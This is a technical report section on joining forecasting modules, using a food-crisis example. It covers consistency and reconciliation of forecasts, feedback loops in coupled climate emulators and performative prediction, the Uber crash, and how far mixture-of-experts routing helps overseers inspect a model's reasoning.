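Training on the outcomes of past questions can also make forecasts more consistent, though not on every test. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that such training reduced a small model's violations of the rule for "A and B" by 75%, but its forecasts for events and their opposites became less consistent.

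However, consistency is a weak requirement. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the test of opposites. For drought and the export ban, the rule for "A and B" allows any joint probability from 0% to 10%, so both the 1% from assuming independence and the 5.5% from the network pass. Developers can use the check to find contradictions between modules, but not to measure how closely the modules' subjects are connected.

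### Reconciling forecasts that must add up

Once a check finds a contradiction, something has to change. This is easiest when the forecasts must satisfy an exact sum. Suppose one module forecasts the national harvest, T, and two others forecast the harvests of the country's two provinces, A and B. Let the gap be g = T − A − B, and let the forecasts' error variances be v_T, v_A and v_B, with a sum of V. If the errors are uncorrelated, the reconciled forecasts are

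T − g × v_T/V,  A + g × v_A/V  and  B + g × v_B/V.

The least reliable forecast therefore changes most. If the national forecast is 10 million tonnes and the two provincial forecasts are 6 and 5.5 million, the provincial forecasts add up to 1.5 million more than the national one. With error variances of 1, 1 and 4 respectively, the national forecast rises to 10.25 million and the provincial forecasts fall to 5.75 and 4.5 million, which add up to the new national forecast.

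A more general version also uses the correlations between the errors. Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman proved in 2019 that, if the original forecasts are unbiased, this version has the lowest total error variance of any linear adjustment that keeps them unbiased. But developers have to estimate the variances and correlations from past errors, which causes the same difficulty as estimating the best weights for a pool.

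If an export ban, a quota and free trade are the only possible outcomes, their probabilities must also add up to 100%. A system that gives each of them 40% has to remove 20 percentage points. Paleka and colleagues tried replacing contradictory forecasts with the nearest consistent ones, according to their trading measure. This made the forecaster more consistent on the rules they enforced, but did not reliably make it more accurate.

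*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) got better results by using the reasoning behind the forecasts. For each question, a language model wrote related questions, for example about the opposite outcome, the other possible outcomes, and stricter or looser versions of the event. GPT-5.1 searched for news and forecast each question separately. A smaller model then read all the forecasts and reasoning together and produced new probabilities. Its training rewarded accuracy and consistency and penalised large changes to the original forecasts.

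They tested it on 1,587 ForecastBench questions, all newer than the smaller model. The table shows how each method changed the original forecaster's Brier score of 0.152 (lower is better).

| Method | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained model that reads forecasts and reasoning | −9.3% |
| Average of ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% |
| Trained model that reads only the forecasts | −2.7% |
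| Language model without special training | +4.0% |

The untrained language model removed every contradiction and still made the forecasts worse, so the gain came from reading the reasoning, not from consistency alone. For example, GPT-5.1 might miss an important article when forecasting a ban but find it when forecasting free trade. The two probabilities would then be inconsistent, and only the reasoning would reveal which one to trust.

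The method handles only strict logical relations, which someone has to identify in advance. Yuan and colleagues leave looser connections, such as a drought making an export ban more likely, to future work.

### Passing on more than the final forecast

Modules can also pass each other representations, or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a model's input. An embedding usually contains much more information than the final forecast.

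Suppose the harvest module gives each of two provinces a 30% chance of harvest failure, one because of drought and the other because of floods. A flood would also wash out the road from the port, so imports would fall short in 80% of failures in the flood-prone province, compared with 20% in the dry one. The chance of both a failure and a shortfall is therefore 24% in the flood-prone province and 6% in the dry one. A trade module that receives only the 30% figure cannot distinguish the provinces. At best it can use the average shortfall rate of 50% and give both of them 15%, which is too low for the first and too high for the second. If it also received a representation of the expected weather, it could learn to give each province a different estimate.

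In October 2025, Bell, Aides and colleagues at Google tested this kind of joining in *Earth AI*. They predicted 20 disaster risk and resilience scores that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency publishes for small areas called census tracts. They used representations from two models. AlphaEarth Foundations summarises satellite images, terrain and climate, while Population Dynamics Foundations summarises maps, web searches, how busy places are, and local weather and air quality. For each score, they trained a set of decision trees on tracts in 80% of counties and tested it on tracts in the other 20%.

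The accuracy measure was R², the share of the variation between tracts that a model explains. Each representation alone had a mean R² of 0.54, and the two together had 0.60.

| Score | Landscape alone | Population alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Coastal flooding | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Social vulnerability | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Drought | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
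| Wildfire | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Mean of all 20 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Joining the two representations worked better than using the better one alone on 17 scores, tied on two and did slightly worse on wildfire. The largest gain was in overall risk, which combines expected losses with a community's vulnerability and resilience, and so depends on both landscape and people.

A router that picked the better representation for each score would have raised the mean to about 0.57, achieving more than half of the average gain without joining the models. Bell and colleagues also did not test an average of the two models' final predictions, so the experiment does not show that passing on representations works better than combining forecasts. The experiment also involved filling in existing scores for other places, which is easier to check than a forecast of future disasters but may not require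 the same skills.

Passing representations between modules also makes the modules harder to separate. Developers need examples that cover both domains to train the model that joins the two modules, and they may have to retrain it whenever either module changes. People also cannot easily interpret the numbers passed between them.

### DARPA's World Modelers programme

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried to join models on a much larger scale. *World Modelers* describes a programme to connect dozens of models through thousands of pathways and produce forecasts in weeks or even hours, instead of the months or years analysts had needed. The forecasts would cover districts and cities one to five years ahead. Food insecurity was the first use, because it depends on climate, water, soil, markets and physical security.

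One part of the programme tried to reduce the work of drawing causal networks. Software read about 40,000 documents and extracted statements such as "conflict reduces food production". Analysts could then assemble these into a diagram with a tool called Causemos. *A Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics Approach for Qualitative Causal Modeling* (Husain, Proulx and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial with 20 East African analysts, who built their diagrams in 30 to 60 minutes instead of weeks. Some included connections they would normally have had no time for, such as the one between fuel costs, foreign currency reserves and food security.

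The analysts also found connections with little or no evidence behind them. Five mentioned features that increased their trust in the system, four described barriers to trusting it, and 11 wanted more data. Husain and colleagues collected the analysts' opinions but did not test whether the diagrams led to accurate forecasts. The diagrams showed only whether one thing raises or lowers another, so they could not supply the 55% in the drought example.

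Other teams connected numerical models. *DARPA World Modelers*, an undated account by the American Institutes for Research, describes 13 models of food security and conflict in East Africa. The teams designed them so that one model could use another's output. For example, a forecast of crop yields could feed a forecast of malnutrition. *Linking agriculture, household and transport modelling for national food security*, by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes a platform for the Horn of Africa that the agency helped to build. The platform joins models of crops, rangeland, households and supply chains. Users can test how a drought, a road closure or a rise in fuel costs would affect food supplies.

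The programme left working tools. CSIRO's platform is open source, and AIR reports that the Gates Foundation continued to develop the programme's shared infrastructure. AIR also lists the US Agency for International Development as a user of some models, but the agency closed in 2025. Columbia University's part of the programme ran from December 2018 to February 2022 and is now inactive, according to the university's *A Symbiotic Agent-Based Network Platform Linking Expert Knowledge and Machine Learning*.

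These accounts show that teams from different fields can connect their models well enough to explore scenarios. They do not compare the joined models' forecasts with later events, or with forecasts from the same models run separately, so it is still unclear whether connecting the models made the forecasts more accurate. This would have been hard to find out within a four-year programme, because there are so few national food crises to test the forecasts on.

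## Errors and feedback between connected models

Connecting models can also make their forecasts worse, because errors in one module's output carry over into the modules that use it. In the food-crisis system, errors pass one way from the weather model to the harvest model, but they can pass back and forth between the trade and politics models.

### Errors in a one-way chain

Developers would normally train the harvest module on recorded rainfall. When the module is used, the growing season is still to come, so it receives the weather module's forecasts instead. This is a distribution shift, and it happens even with the best possible weather module, because forecasts vary less than the weather does.

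Suppose rainfall in the growing season is normally distributed with a mean of 500 mm and a standard deviation of 100 mm. The harvest fails if rainfall is below 370 mm, which happens in about 10% of years. A weather module that explains half of the variance gives best estimates with a standard deviation of about 71 mm, and these fall below 370 mm in only 3% of years. A harvest module that receives only the best estimate would predict failure about a third as often as it happens, even if it had learned the threshold exactly and the weather forecasts were unbiased.

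One remedy is to pass on the whole distribution instead of only the best estimate. If the best estimate for this year is 450 mm, the system can draw 1,000 rainfall totals from the weather module's distribution and run the harvest module on each. About 130 of them will be below 370 mm, where the harvest fails, so the chance of failure is 13% instead of zero. This works only if the weather module's distribution is calibrated and the draws preserve the dependence between districts.

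Developers can also train the harvest module on past forecasts instead of recorded rain, so it learns how often a forecast of 450 mm precedes a failure. Weather services have used both kinds of training for decades. They call training on recorded conditions "perfect prog" (perfect prognosis) and training on a model's own forecasts "model output statistics". The second method corrects the weather module's usual errors, but it needs a long archive of forecasts for years that were not in that module's training data. Developers also have to refit the harvest module whenever the weather module changes.

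### The Uber crash

A chain can also discard information that an earlier module had. On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out what the software did second by second.

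The first part of the car's software detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". The next part predicted the object's path from its label and earlier positions, and the car planned its own movements around that path. But whenever a label changed, the path predictor stopped using the object's earlier positions.

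| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
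| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software tracked the woman until the crash but never labelled her as a pedestrian. After most label changes, the path predictor treated her as a stationary object that had just appeared. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the predictor predicted that she would move along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would, although she was walking across it. The software also did not include crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible intentions.

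The car could have stopped without the right label, since the woman's successive positions showed an object moving towards the car's lane. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians who cross anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version predicted her path and braked more than four seconds before the original impact. But Uber made several changes at once, so the simulation does not show that keeping the history alone would have been enough.

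Much of what went wrong was outside the software. The NTSB named the safety operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier, and it rarely checked the recordings of their behaviour. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

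Uber's decisions about braking removed further protection. When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held off braking for one second because Uber was worried about false alarms. After that, Uber had designed it to brake hard only if this would prevent a collision, not just soften one.

Uber had also turned off Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, because its radar could interfere with Uber's, which used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands from the two systems. In Volvo's simulations, the built-in system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on rules for which system had priority, so that both could run at the same time.

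### When two modules feed each other

Uber's path predictor did not send its results back to the part that labelled objects. Modules that each correct their own errors can still be unstable when connected in a loop.

Suppose that the trade module forecasts grain prices and the politics module forecasts export restrictions, and that both update every week. Let x and y be their errors, measured on a common scale. Each week, new data remove 20% of each module's error, but the module also takes in 30% of the other's. Next week's errors are then

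x′ = 0.8x + 0.3y
y′ = 0.3x + 0.8y.

Developers who test the trade module on its own would give it the true export restrictions, so y would be 0. Its error would shrink by 20% a week, and only about 1% would remain after 20 weeks. The politics module would do equally well in the same test.

When the modules run together, adding the two equations gives

x′ + y′ = 1.1(x + y).

The joint error therefore grows by 10% a week. If both errors start at 1, they are 1.1 after one week, 1.21 after two and about 6.7 (1.1²⁰) after 20.

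Subtracting the equations gives x′ − y′ = 0.5(x − y), so any difference between the two modules' errors halves each week. The errors become more alike as both forecasts get worse, and people who take agreement as a sign of accuracy would become more confident.

More generally, let each module keep a share a of its own error, and let b and c be the shares that the two modules take from each other. If all three are positive, the errors die out only if

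a + √(bc) < 1.

In the example, this sum is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. If the modules took in only 10% of each other's errors, the sum would be 0.9, and the joint error would shrink by 10% a week.

In a one-way chain, c is 0, so the errors always die out if a is below 1, but they can still do harm before then. If the politics module starts with an error of 1 and the trade module with none, the trade module's error rises to 0.61 after four or five weeks, then fades.

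The direction of the effect also matters. If c were −0.3, so that an overly high price forecast lowered the forecast of restrictions, the errors would swing back and forth but shrink by about 15% a week.

In real systems, errors usually stop growing at some point, which leaves a forecast that is stable but wrong. The loop between trade and politics may also be stable in quiet years and become unstable in a crisis, when the connection is stronger.

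### SamudrACE: training modules apart, then together

The best evidence about feedback loops comes from climate emulators, neural networks that imitate physics-based climate models using much less computation. Researchers can run an emulator for centuries of simulated time and compare its output with that of the physics-based model.

In *SamudrACE*, Duncan, Wu and colleagues (2025) joined ACE2, an emulator of the atmosphere and land, to Samudra, an ocean emulator that they extended to cover sea ice. The joined system imitates CM4, a US climate model, with greenhouse gases at pre-industrial levels. They trained it on 155 years of a CM4 simulation and kept the last 40 years for testing.

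The modules exchange results every five simulated days:

1. ACE2 advances the atmosphere in 20 steps of six hours, using the latest sea surface temperature and sea ice.
2. A program called a coupler averages the resulting flows of heat and water at the surface, and the force of the wind on it, over the five days.
3. Samudra uses these averages to advance the ocean by one step of five days.
4. The new sea surface temperature and sea ice go back to ACE2.

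A 40-year run repeats this exchange about 2,900 times, so a small mismatch can build up. During the first stage of training, however, each module received the other's half of the climate from the CM4 records rather than from the other module, as in the tests of the trade and politics modules.

When Duncan and colleagues first connected the modules, the long-run average surface temperature had a typical error of 2.27°C. They then froze ACE2 and continued to train Samudra on ACE2's output, over sequences of 20 days. This reduced the error to 0.36°C, and much of the improvement came after a single pass through the data. Finally, they trained both modules together. A combined error measure for all variables fell from 0.23 at first connection to 0.052 after training Samudra alone and 0.048 after joint training, so most of the benefit came from adapting one module to the other's actual output.

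Much of the original error came from a timing mistake. The ocean records were five-day averages, which best represent the middle of each period, but the team had matched them to the end. This misaligned the ocean and atmosphere records by two and a half days. Correcting the timing largely removed the big errors in sea surface temperature that had appeared when the models were connected. The published version still uses the old timing because the corrected version did slightly worse on some other measures, including the strength of El Niño.

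Sea ice caused a similar problem. The team had prepared the atmosphere and ocean data separately, and small differences in the ice along coasts produced large temperature errors once they connected the modules. Training Samudra on the ice data prepared for the atmosphere fixed this. Duncan and colleagues point out that exchanging physical quantities made such mistakes easy to notice, whereas exchanging the networks' internal representations might hide them.

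The final system was stable, and its average errors over the 40 test years were about as small as those of the separate modules. It also produced El Niño, an irregular warming of the tropical Pacific. Neither module can produce it alone, because El Niño depends on a loop in which warmer water weakens the winds and weaker winds let the water warm further.

In the system's 200-year runs, the cold phase, La Niña, reached only 1.6°C below normal, compared with 2.4°C in CM4, and the swings were too regular. Duncan and colleagues do not expect the system to work for a climate with rising carbon dioxide, because its training data included no such rise.

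### Joining modules without retraining them

Antonio, Strommen and colleagues (2026), in *ACE2-NEMO*, connected a version of ACE2 to NEMO, a physics-based ocean model, without joint training. This version of ACE2 had learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of the weather since 1940. NEMO's ocean started about 1°C warmer than the ERA5 data for the same period, so ACE2 received unfamiliar inputs from the beginning.

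Early versions drifted. Sea ice kept growing, and the sea level fell by about a metre a year, while the real sea level rises by about 4 mm a year. One cause was that the rain and evaporation from ACE2 did not balance the river water, which NEMO took from fixed averages. The team made NEMO remove the imbalance at every step.

Over many icy areas, the heat flow from ACE2 did not match the temperature difference between the air and the ice, so Antonio and colleagues replaced these flows with standard physical formulas. They also removed the heat flows at some icy points near coasts, where large values had made the model crash. The modules also defined sea ice differently, with NEMO using the share of the ocean that ice covered and ACE2 using the share of the whole grid cell.

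With these repairs, the system ran for at least 100 years without noticeable global drift. But its El Niño was extremely weak, and its temperature swings looked like random noise. The winds in ACE2 responded too little to differences in sea temperature to keep an El Niño going. They were also too weak when the team gave ACE2 recorded sea temperatures from another climate model, so the connection to NEMO does not fully explain the fault.

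SamudrACE also uses a version of ACE2, and its winds responded realistically. Antonio and colleagues suggest that joint training may be the reason, since a module that always receives recorded sea temperatures cannot learn how its own winds would change them. The two versions had different training data, so this comparison does not establish that joint training made the difference.

Another fault appeared in a run with historical carbon dioxide levels. The simulated sea surface cooled after 1980, while the real one warmed, because the sunlight reaching the ocean in ACE2 decreased too quickly. This fault would not have appeared in a test with constant carbon dioxide.

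Climate modellers had similar trouble with drift in the 1980s and 1990s, when they began to connect physics-based models of the atmosphere and ocean. Their usual remedy was flux adjustment. They calculated how much heat and fresh water the ocean model needed in each place and season to stay near the observed climate, subtracted what the atmosphere model supplied, and added the difference at every time step. In some places, these corrections were as large as the flows of heat and water themselves. By about 2000, better models such as Britain's HadCM3 could run without the corrections.

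Flux adjustment can stop a steady drift, but it cannot fix a feedback that is too strong. In the trade and politics example, adding a constant to either equation changes the point at which the errors balance, but any departure from that point still grows by 10% a week. Corrections that suit today's climate may also be wrong for a warmer one. The water correction in ACE2-NEMO resembles flux adjustment, although NEMO recalculates it at every step.

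Aggarwal, Watson-Parris and Chapman (2026), in *FASST*, built a system that needed less repair. They trained emulators of the atmosphere and sea ice independently, on different simulations, and connected them to a physics-based ocean model called POP2. Every six hours, the atmosphere emulator calculates the winds, heat flows and rain from sunlight and the current and previous day's sea temperature and ice, without using its own earlier output. An error in the atmosphere can therefore last only if it changes the ocean or the ice.

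FASST ran for 140 years without any correction that pulled the sea temperature back to a target. The average sea surface temperature first rose to nearly 20°C and took 31 years to settle. It then averaged 18.15°C, compared with 18.10°C in the reference climate model. However, the tropical Pacific was too cold, and its temperature varied too little, with a standard deviation of 0.62°C instead of 1.02°C. This may be partly because the emulator's wind forces were among its least accurate outputs.

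Aggarwal and colleagues also tested the loop directly by warming the top 100 metres of the ocean by 2°C and comparing the result with an otherwise identical run without the warming. The difference in average surface temperature fell by about 15% a year, from 1.90°C in the first year to 0.98°C four years later. This is good evidence that the loop reduces a global disturbance of this kind, but the test covered only one disturbance over five years. Developers could test the food-crisis system similarly, by raising one price forecast and checking whether the effect fades over the following weeks.

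### Passing on randomness

Even SamudrACE had too little slow variation, perhaps partly because its atmosphere module passed a single best estimate to the ocean module. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the possible weather, which is calmer than most real weather. The ocean module then receives too few of the strong winds and sudden changes in heat that disturb a real ocean.

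Wu, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Emulation of a Fully Coupled Preindustrial E3SMv3 Simulation*, tested a version with a random atmosphere. They used the SamudrACE design to imitate E3SMv3, a climate model funded by the US Department of Energy. For each training example, the atmosphere module produced two possible versions of the weather, and each drove its own version of the ocean. The main part of the training score for each quantity was

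½(|X₁ − y| + |X₂ − y|) − ½|X₁ − X₂|,

where X₁ and X₂ are the two predictions, y is the value in E3SMv3, and lower is better. The first term favours predictions close to the right value. The second gives credit for spread, so the modules have no incentive to return the same average twice.

Wu and colleagues also trained a version without randomness. Both versions varied much less than E3SMv3, but the random one came closer. Where the Gulf Stream leaves the US coast, monthly sea temperatures had a standard deviation around their seasonal average of 1.27°C in E3SMv3, 0.74°C in the random version and 0.55°C in the version without randomness. Near the edge of the Arctic sea ice, the random version had 70% of E3SMv3's variability and the other version had 52%.

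The team trained each version twice from different random starting points. One of the two systems without randomness produced an El Niño that recurred at almost regular intervals. The peak in its spectrum, which shows how much of the variation occurs at each frequency, was about 6.6 times too strong. Yet its long-run average temperature was as accurate as that of the other system without randomness, with errors of 0.66°C and 0.67°C, so developers who checked only averages would have missed the fault. Both systems with randomness had realistic, irregular swings. There were only two runs of each kind, and the versions also differed in how many steps were scored during training, so randomness may not explain the whole difference.

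The random system ran for 500 years without global drift but had a large error in the Nordic Seas. There, the ocean module's average surface temperature was off by 0.15°C when it received recorded atmospheric data and by 2.1°C when connected to the atmosphere module. A small mistake in the position of the ice edge changes the heat flows above it, which moves the edge further. The recorded data had kept correcting this mistake, much as the true export restrictions did for the trade module. Inconsistent ice records probably made the error worse.

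| System | Joint training | Longest reported run | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| SamudrACE | Ocean first, then both | 200 years | El Niño too regular, La Niña too weak |
| ACE2-NEMO | None | At least 100 years, after repairs | Almost no El Niño, false cooling after 1980 |
| FASST | None | 140 years, including 31 to settle | Weak El Niño, cold tropical Pacific |
| Random E3SMv3 emulator | Both together | 500 years | Nordic Seas error, too little variability |

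Joint training is clearly useful but not essential for stability, since FASST was stable without it. All four systems could run for a century or more, but they all got some of the variation wrong. These errors are a serious weakness for forecasting crises, because crises are departures from the average.

A food-crisis system would also have much less data for joint training. When Duncan and colleagues varied the amount of data for the ocean module, most average errors stopped improving at about 80 years of data, but the model's representation of El Niño kept improving up to 160. A climate model can generate 160 years of consistent records for every module, but trade and politics have only one history, and their rules keep changing.

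### The loop through the world

Modules can also affect each other without exchanging any data, because people act on published forecasts. If the trade module predicts a sharp rise in grain prices, traders may hoard grain and governments may ban exports. Those reactions would change the events that the politics module predicts and the data later used to train both modules.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose forecasts change what they forecast. Suppose that grain prices would rise by 10% if nobody published a forecast, and that each percentage point in a published forecast adds half a point to the actual rise because people hoard grain. A forecast of 10% then leads to a rise of 15%. If developers retrain the module on that result and publish a forecast of 15%, prices rise by 17.5%. With repeated retraining, the forecast and the outcome both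 approach 20%.

If each point in the forecast added 1.2 points, the same process would give rises of 22%, 36% and 54%, and would never settle. Retraining normally corrects a model's errors, but here it would make the problem worse each time.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition under which repeated retraining settles down:

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most that the distribution of outcomes can shift per unit of change in the model's parameters. γ and β describe the loss, the error measure that training minimises. γ is the least that the loss curves as the parameters change, so a high γ means that the best parameters are sharply defined. β is the most that the slope of the loss can change per unit of change in the parameters or the data. For a forecast of one number with squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1. The example with 0.5 meets this condition,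 and the one with 1.2 does not.

The proof assumes that γ is above zero, which is generally false for large neural networks. It also assumes that the data depend only on the current model, so the result does not directly apply if people remember earlier forecasts or distrust the system after a false alarm.

A feedback loop can also settle on a forecast that makes the outcome worse. In the first example, the final forecast of 20% is accurate, but prices would have risen by only 10% without the forecast.

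A useful forecast can look wrong because people act on it. Suppose the chance of a food crisis is 30% without a warning, and aid agencies respond to warnings in a way that lowers the chance by half a percentage point for each percentage point in the forecast. A forecast of 30% then reduces the chance to 15%. Over many cases, the system would appear to overstate the risk twofold, although its warnings had prevented half of the crises. If developers kept retraining it on the outcomes, its forecasts would settle at 20%, and the chance of a crisis would also settle at 20%, up from 15% before the retraining.

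To measure how forecasts change the outcomes they predict, developers need to record which forecasts they published, who received them and what those people did. Without these records, a module that learns from past crises cannot distinguish a district that was never in danger from one where a crisis was averted because of a warning. Developers could also release some low-stakes forecasts, such as those for local prices, in a random selection of districts and compare the outcomes with those elsewhere.

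## What a modular design lets people see

Records from inside the system can also help people find out why a forecast was wrong, which is the first of the two safety arguments for modules. Modularity makes it easy to record which modules the food-crisis system used and what they passed to each other, but it does little to help an overseer learn how each module arrived at its output.

### Three levels of inspection

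For the first level, developers only have to log each call to a module. The second level is also simple if the modules are separate programs, because they must exchange data, which developers can save. People can read that data if the interface consists of named quantities.

At the third level, how much people can see depends on the module. If the harvest module is a neural network with millions of weights, a record that it returned 30% does not explain why. If it is a short formula relating yield to rain, an agronomist can follow it, but that is because the formula is simple, not because the system is modular. A single short formula that forecast food crises directly would be just as easy to follow.

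| Design | Which modules ran | What they exchanged | How each reached its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models joined by code | In the log | Named quantities | Clear only for simple models |
| One LLM with specialist tools | In the log | Named quantities, but the LLM may ignore them | Clear only for simple tools |
| One LLM in several roles | In the log | Text, which may leave out what mattered | Hidden |
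| Mixture of experts | Expert numbers for every token and layer | Long lists of unnamed numbers | Mostly hidden |

### Tracing a wrong forecast

Suppose the system gave a 14% chance of a food crisis, and the crisis happened. Investigators can rerun the system with facts in place of forecasts and see what changes, though the crisis alone does not prove that anything went wrong.

In this case, the growing season was very dry and the neighbouring state banned grain exports. Given the recorded rain, the harvest module puts the chance of a failed harvest at 90% instead of 30%. Given the ban, the trade module puts the chance of an import shortfall after a failed harvest at 85% instead of 40%.

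| Facts supplied | Harvest fails | Imports fall short if it does | Food crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 40% | 14% |
| Rain | 90% | 40% | 32% |
| Export ban | 30% | 85% | 24% |
| Both | 90% | 85% | 62% |

With both facts, the system would have forecast 62%, so the harvest and trade modules responded appropriately. Most of the error came from the weather and politics forecasts. If the answer had stayed near 14%, investigators would have looked for a fault later in the chain, such as an interface that dropped part of the harvest forecast.

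Investigators still need many past forecasts to separate mistakes from bad luck. For the weather module, they can check thousands of district records. Suppose the politics module gave the ban a 10% chance and had given the same forecast in 40 earlier cases. If bans followed in 12 of those cases instead of about four, the module probably underestimates the risk. A general model that returned only the 14% would leave investigators no separate forecast of the ban to check.

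Some faults do not show up in any module's record. The weather and politics modules could both be calibrated while the system underestimates how often droughts and bans coincide. The log would also look normal if an epidemic closed the ports and no module covered health.

### Whether experts match human concepts

In a mixture of experts, the log lists which sub-networks, called experts, processed each token. This would be informative if one expert handled farming and another handled politics.

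In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) found no obvious specialisation by topic among the experts in Mixtral, an open language model with eight experts per layer. The router distributed scientific papers from arXiv, biology abstracts and philosophy papers among the experts in very similar proportions, and only a set of computer-generated mathematics problems differed slightly. The router's choices depended more on the form of the text. For example, it sent the indentation in code to the same experts. In a middle layer, neighbouring tokens had the same first-choice expert about 24–28% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

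Later studies measured this in other models. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, sorted exam questions into nine domains, such as chemistry and law, and listed the experts that each domain used most. For each pair of domains, they divided the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one. This ratio, which is 1 for identical lists, averaged about 0.87 in all three models they tested. In one layer, four of the 64 experts received 70% of the routing weight.

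Switching off the most-used experts in a single layer of one model reduced its correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%. The team did not switch off other experts for comparison, so we can't tell how much more these ones matter. By default, the team also recorded the routing only at a question's last token. Multiple-choice questions often end the same way, which may have made the domains look more alike than they are.

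There are far more topics than experts, so each expert has to cover several. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested whether those topics are related. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal numbers into many "features", each ideally responding to one narrow topic or pattern. For each expert in a layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, they found the 20 features that best predicted its use, then grouped the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 in one cluster. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters, compared with about 16.6 under random assignment.

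Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons for this mixture. Unrelated topics rarely occur together, so they can share an expert without interfering much. Load balancing also spreads text on one subject across many experts if each training batch covers only a few subjects.

The experts can still be described to some extent. The team had a language model describe each expert from its features, then tested how well a model could use the description to predict when the expert would run. These descriptions scored 0.49, compared with 0.30 for descriptions based on the tokens the expert usually processed.

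Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found more order in single neurons. They tested how well individual neurons in 12 models indicated 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of code. Neurons inside experts did better than those in dense models, which use all their weights for every token. The researchers searched every expert in every layer, which gave them many neurons to choose from, but the experts' neurons still did better than those in a dense model with about as many weights in total.

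Some researchers describe whole experts as specialists in small tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Such an expert is easy to describe, but knowing that it ran would not help an overseer tell whether a forecast took export bans into account.

The answer may also depend on the type of model. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) reports that models handling both images and text do develop experts for particular domains.

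### Training experts to specialise

Developers can also train experts to specialise. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) did this without subject labels, using the fact that a document usually stays on one subject. During training, the router chose a pool of experts for each document, and every token in the document had to use experts from that pool.

When the team grouped text by which of EMO's experts processed it, the groups matched subjects such as health or US politics. In an ordinary mixture of experts trained on the same data, the groups matched types of word, such as prepositions. When the team kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to each subject, accuracy fell by about one percentage point in EMO and by more than ten in the ordinary model. To make training stable, the team had to balance the experts' load across many documents at once, which fits the explanation in *RouterInterp*.

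*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) instead uses very small experts, with 262,144 in each layer. Many responded to narrow topics, such as chemical compounds, and removing the ones associated with the programming language Python mainly harmed the model's performance in Python. The labels may not always fit, however. The team named one expert "Bay Areas", but in seven of the ten examples they printed for it, the highlighted word is "Water", in names such as Portland Water Bureau.

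In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) present MoE-X, a model designed to make the neurons inside each expert easier to interpret. Most of its neurons output exactly zero for any given token, and the router favours experts with few active neurons. They trained it on records of chess games, because the neurons can be checked against the actual position on the board. They report two scores, and higher is better for both. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron identifies each property of the board, and reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the position.

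| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Monet, better of two versions | 0.312 | 0.528 |

The ordinary mixture of experts already achieved nearly all the gain in coverage. Monet did worse than the dense model, although its developers had found that they could remove topics from it quite precisely. A model can therefore be interpretable by one measure and not by another, so developers should choose the measure that matches what overseers need to know.

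The specialised models performed about as well as ordinary ones in these tests. EMO scored lower than the ordinary model on four of five groups of tests, by at most 1.9 points. The largest Monet averaged 51.1% on eight tests, against 52.0% for a dense model of similar size. MoE-X was compared with ordinary mixtures of experts by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. On one set of web text, the small MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.42, against 18.36 for its ordinary counterpart. The medium-sized version did better than its counterpart, with 14.78 against 15.43. All of these models are much smaller than the leading ones, where specialisation could affect performance differently.

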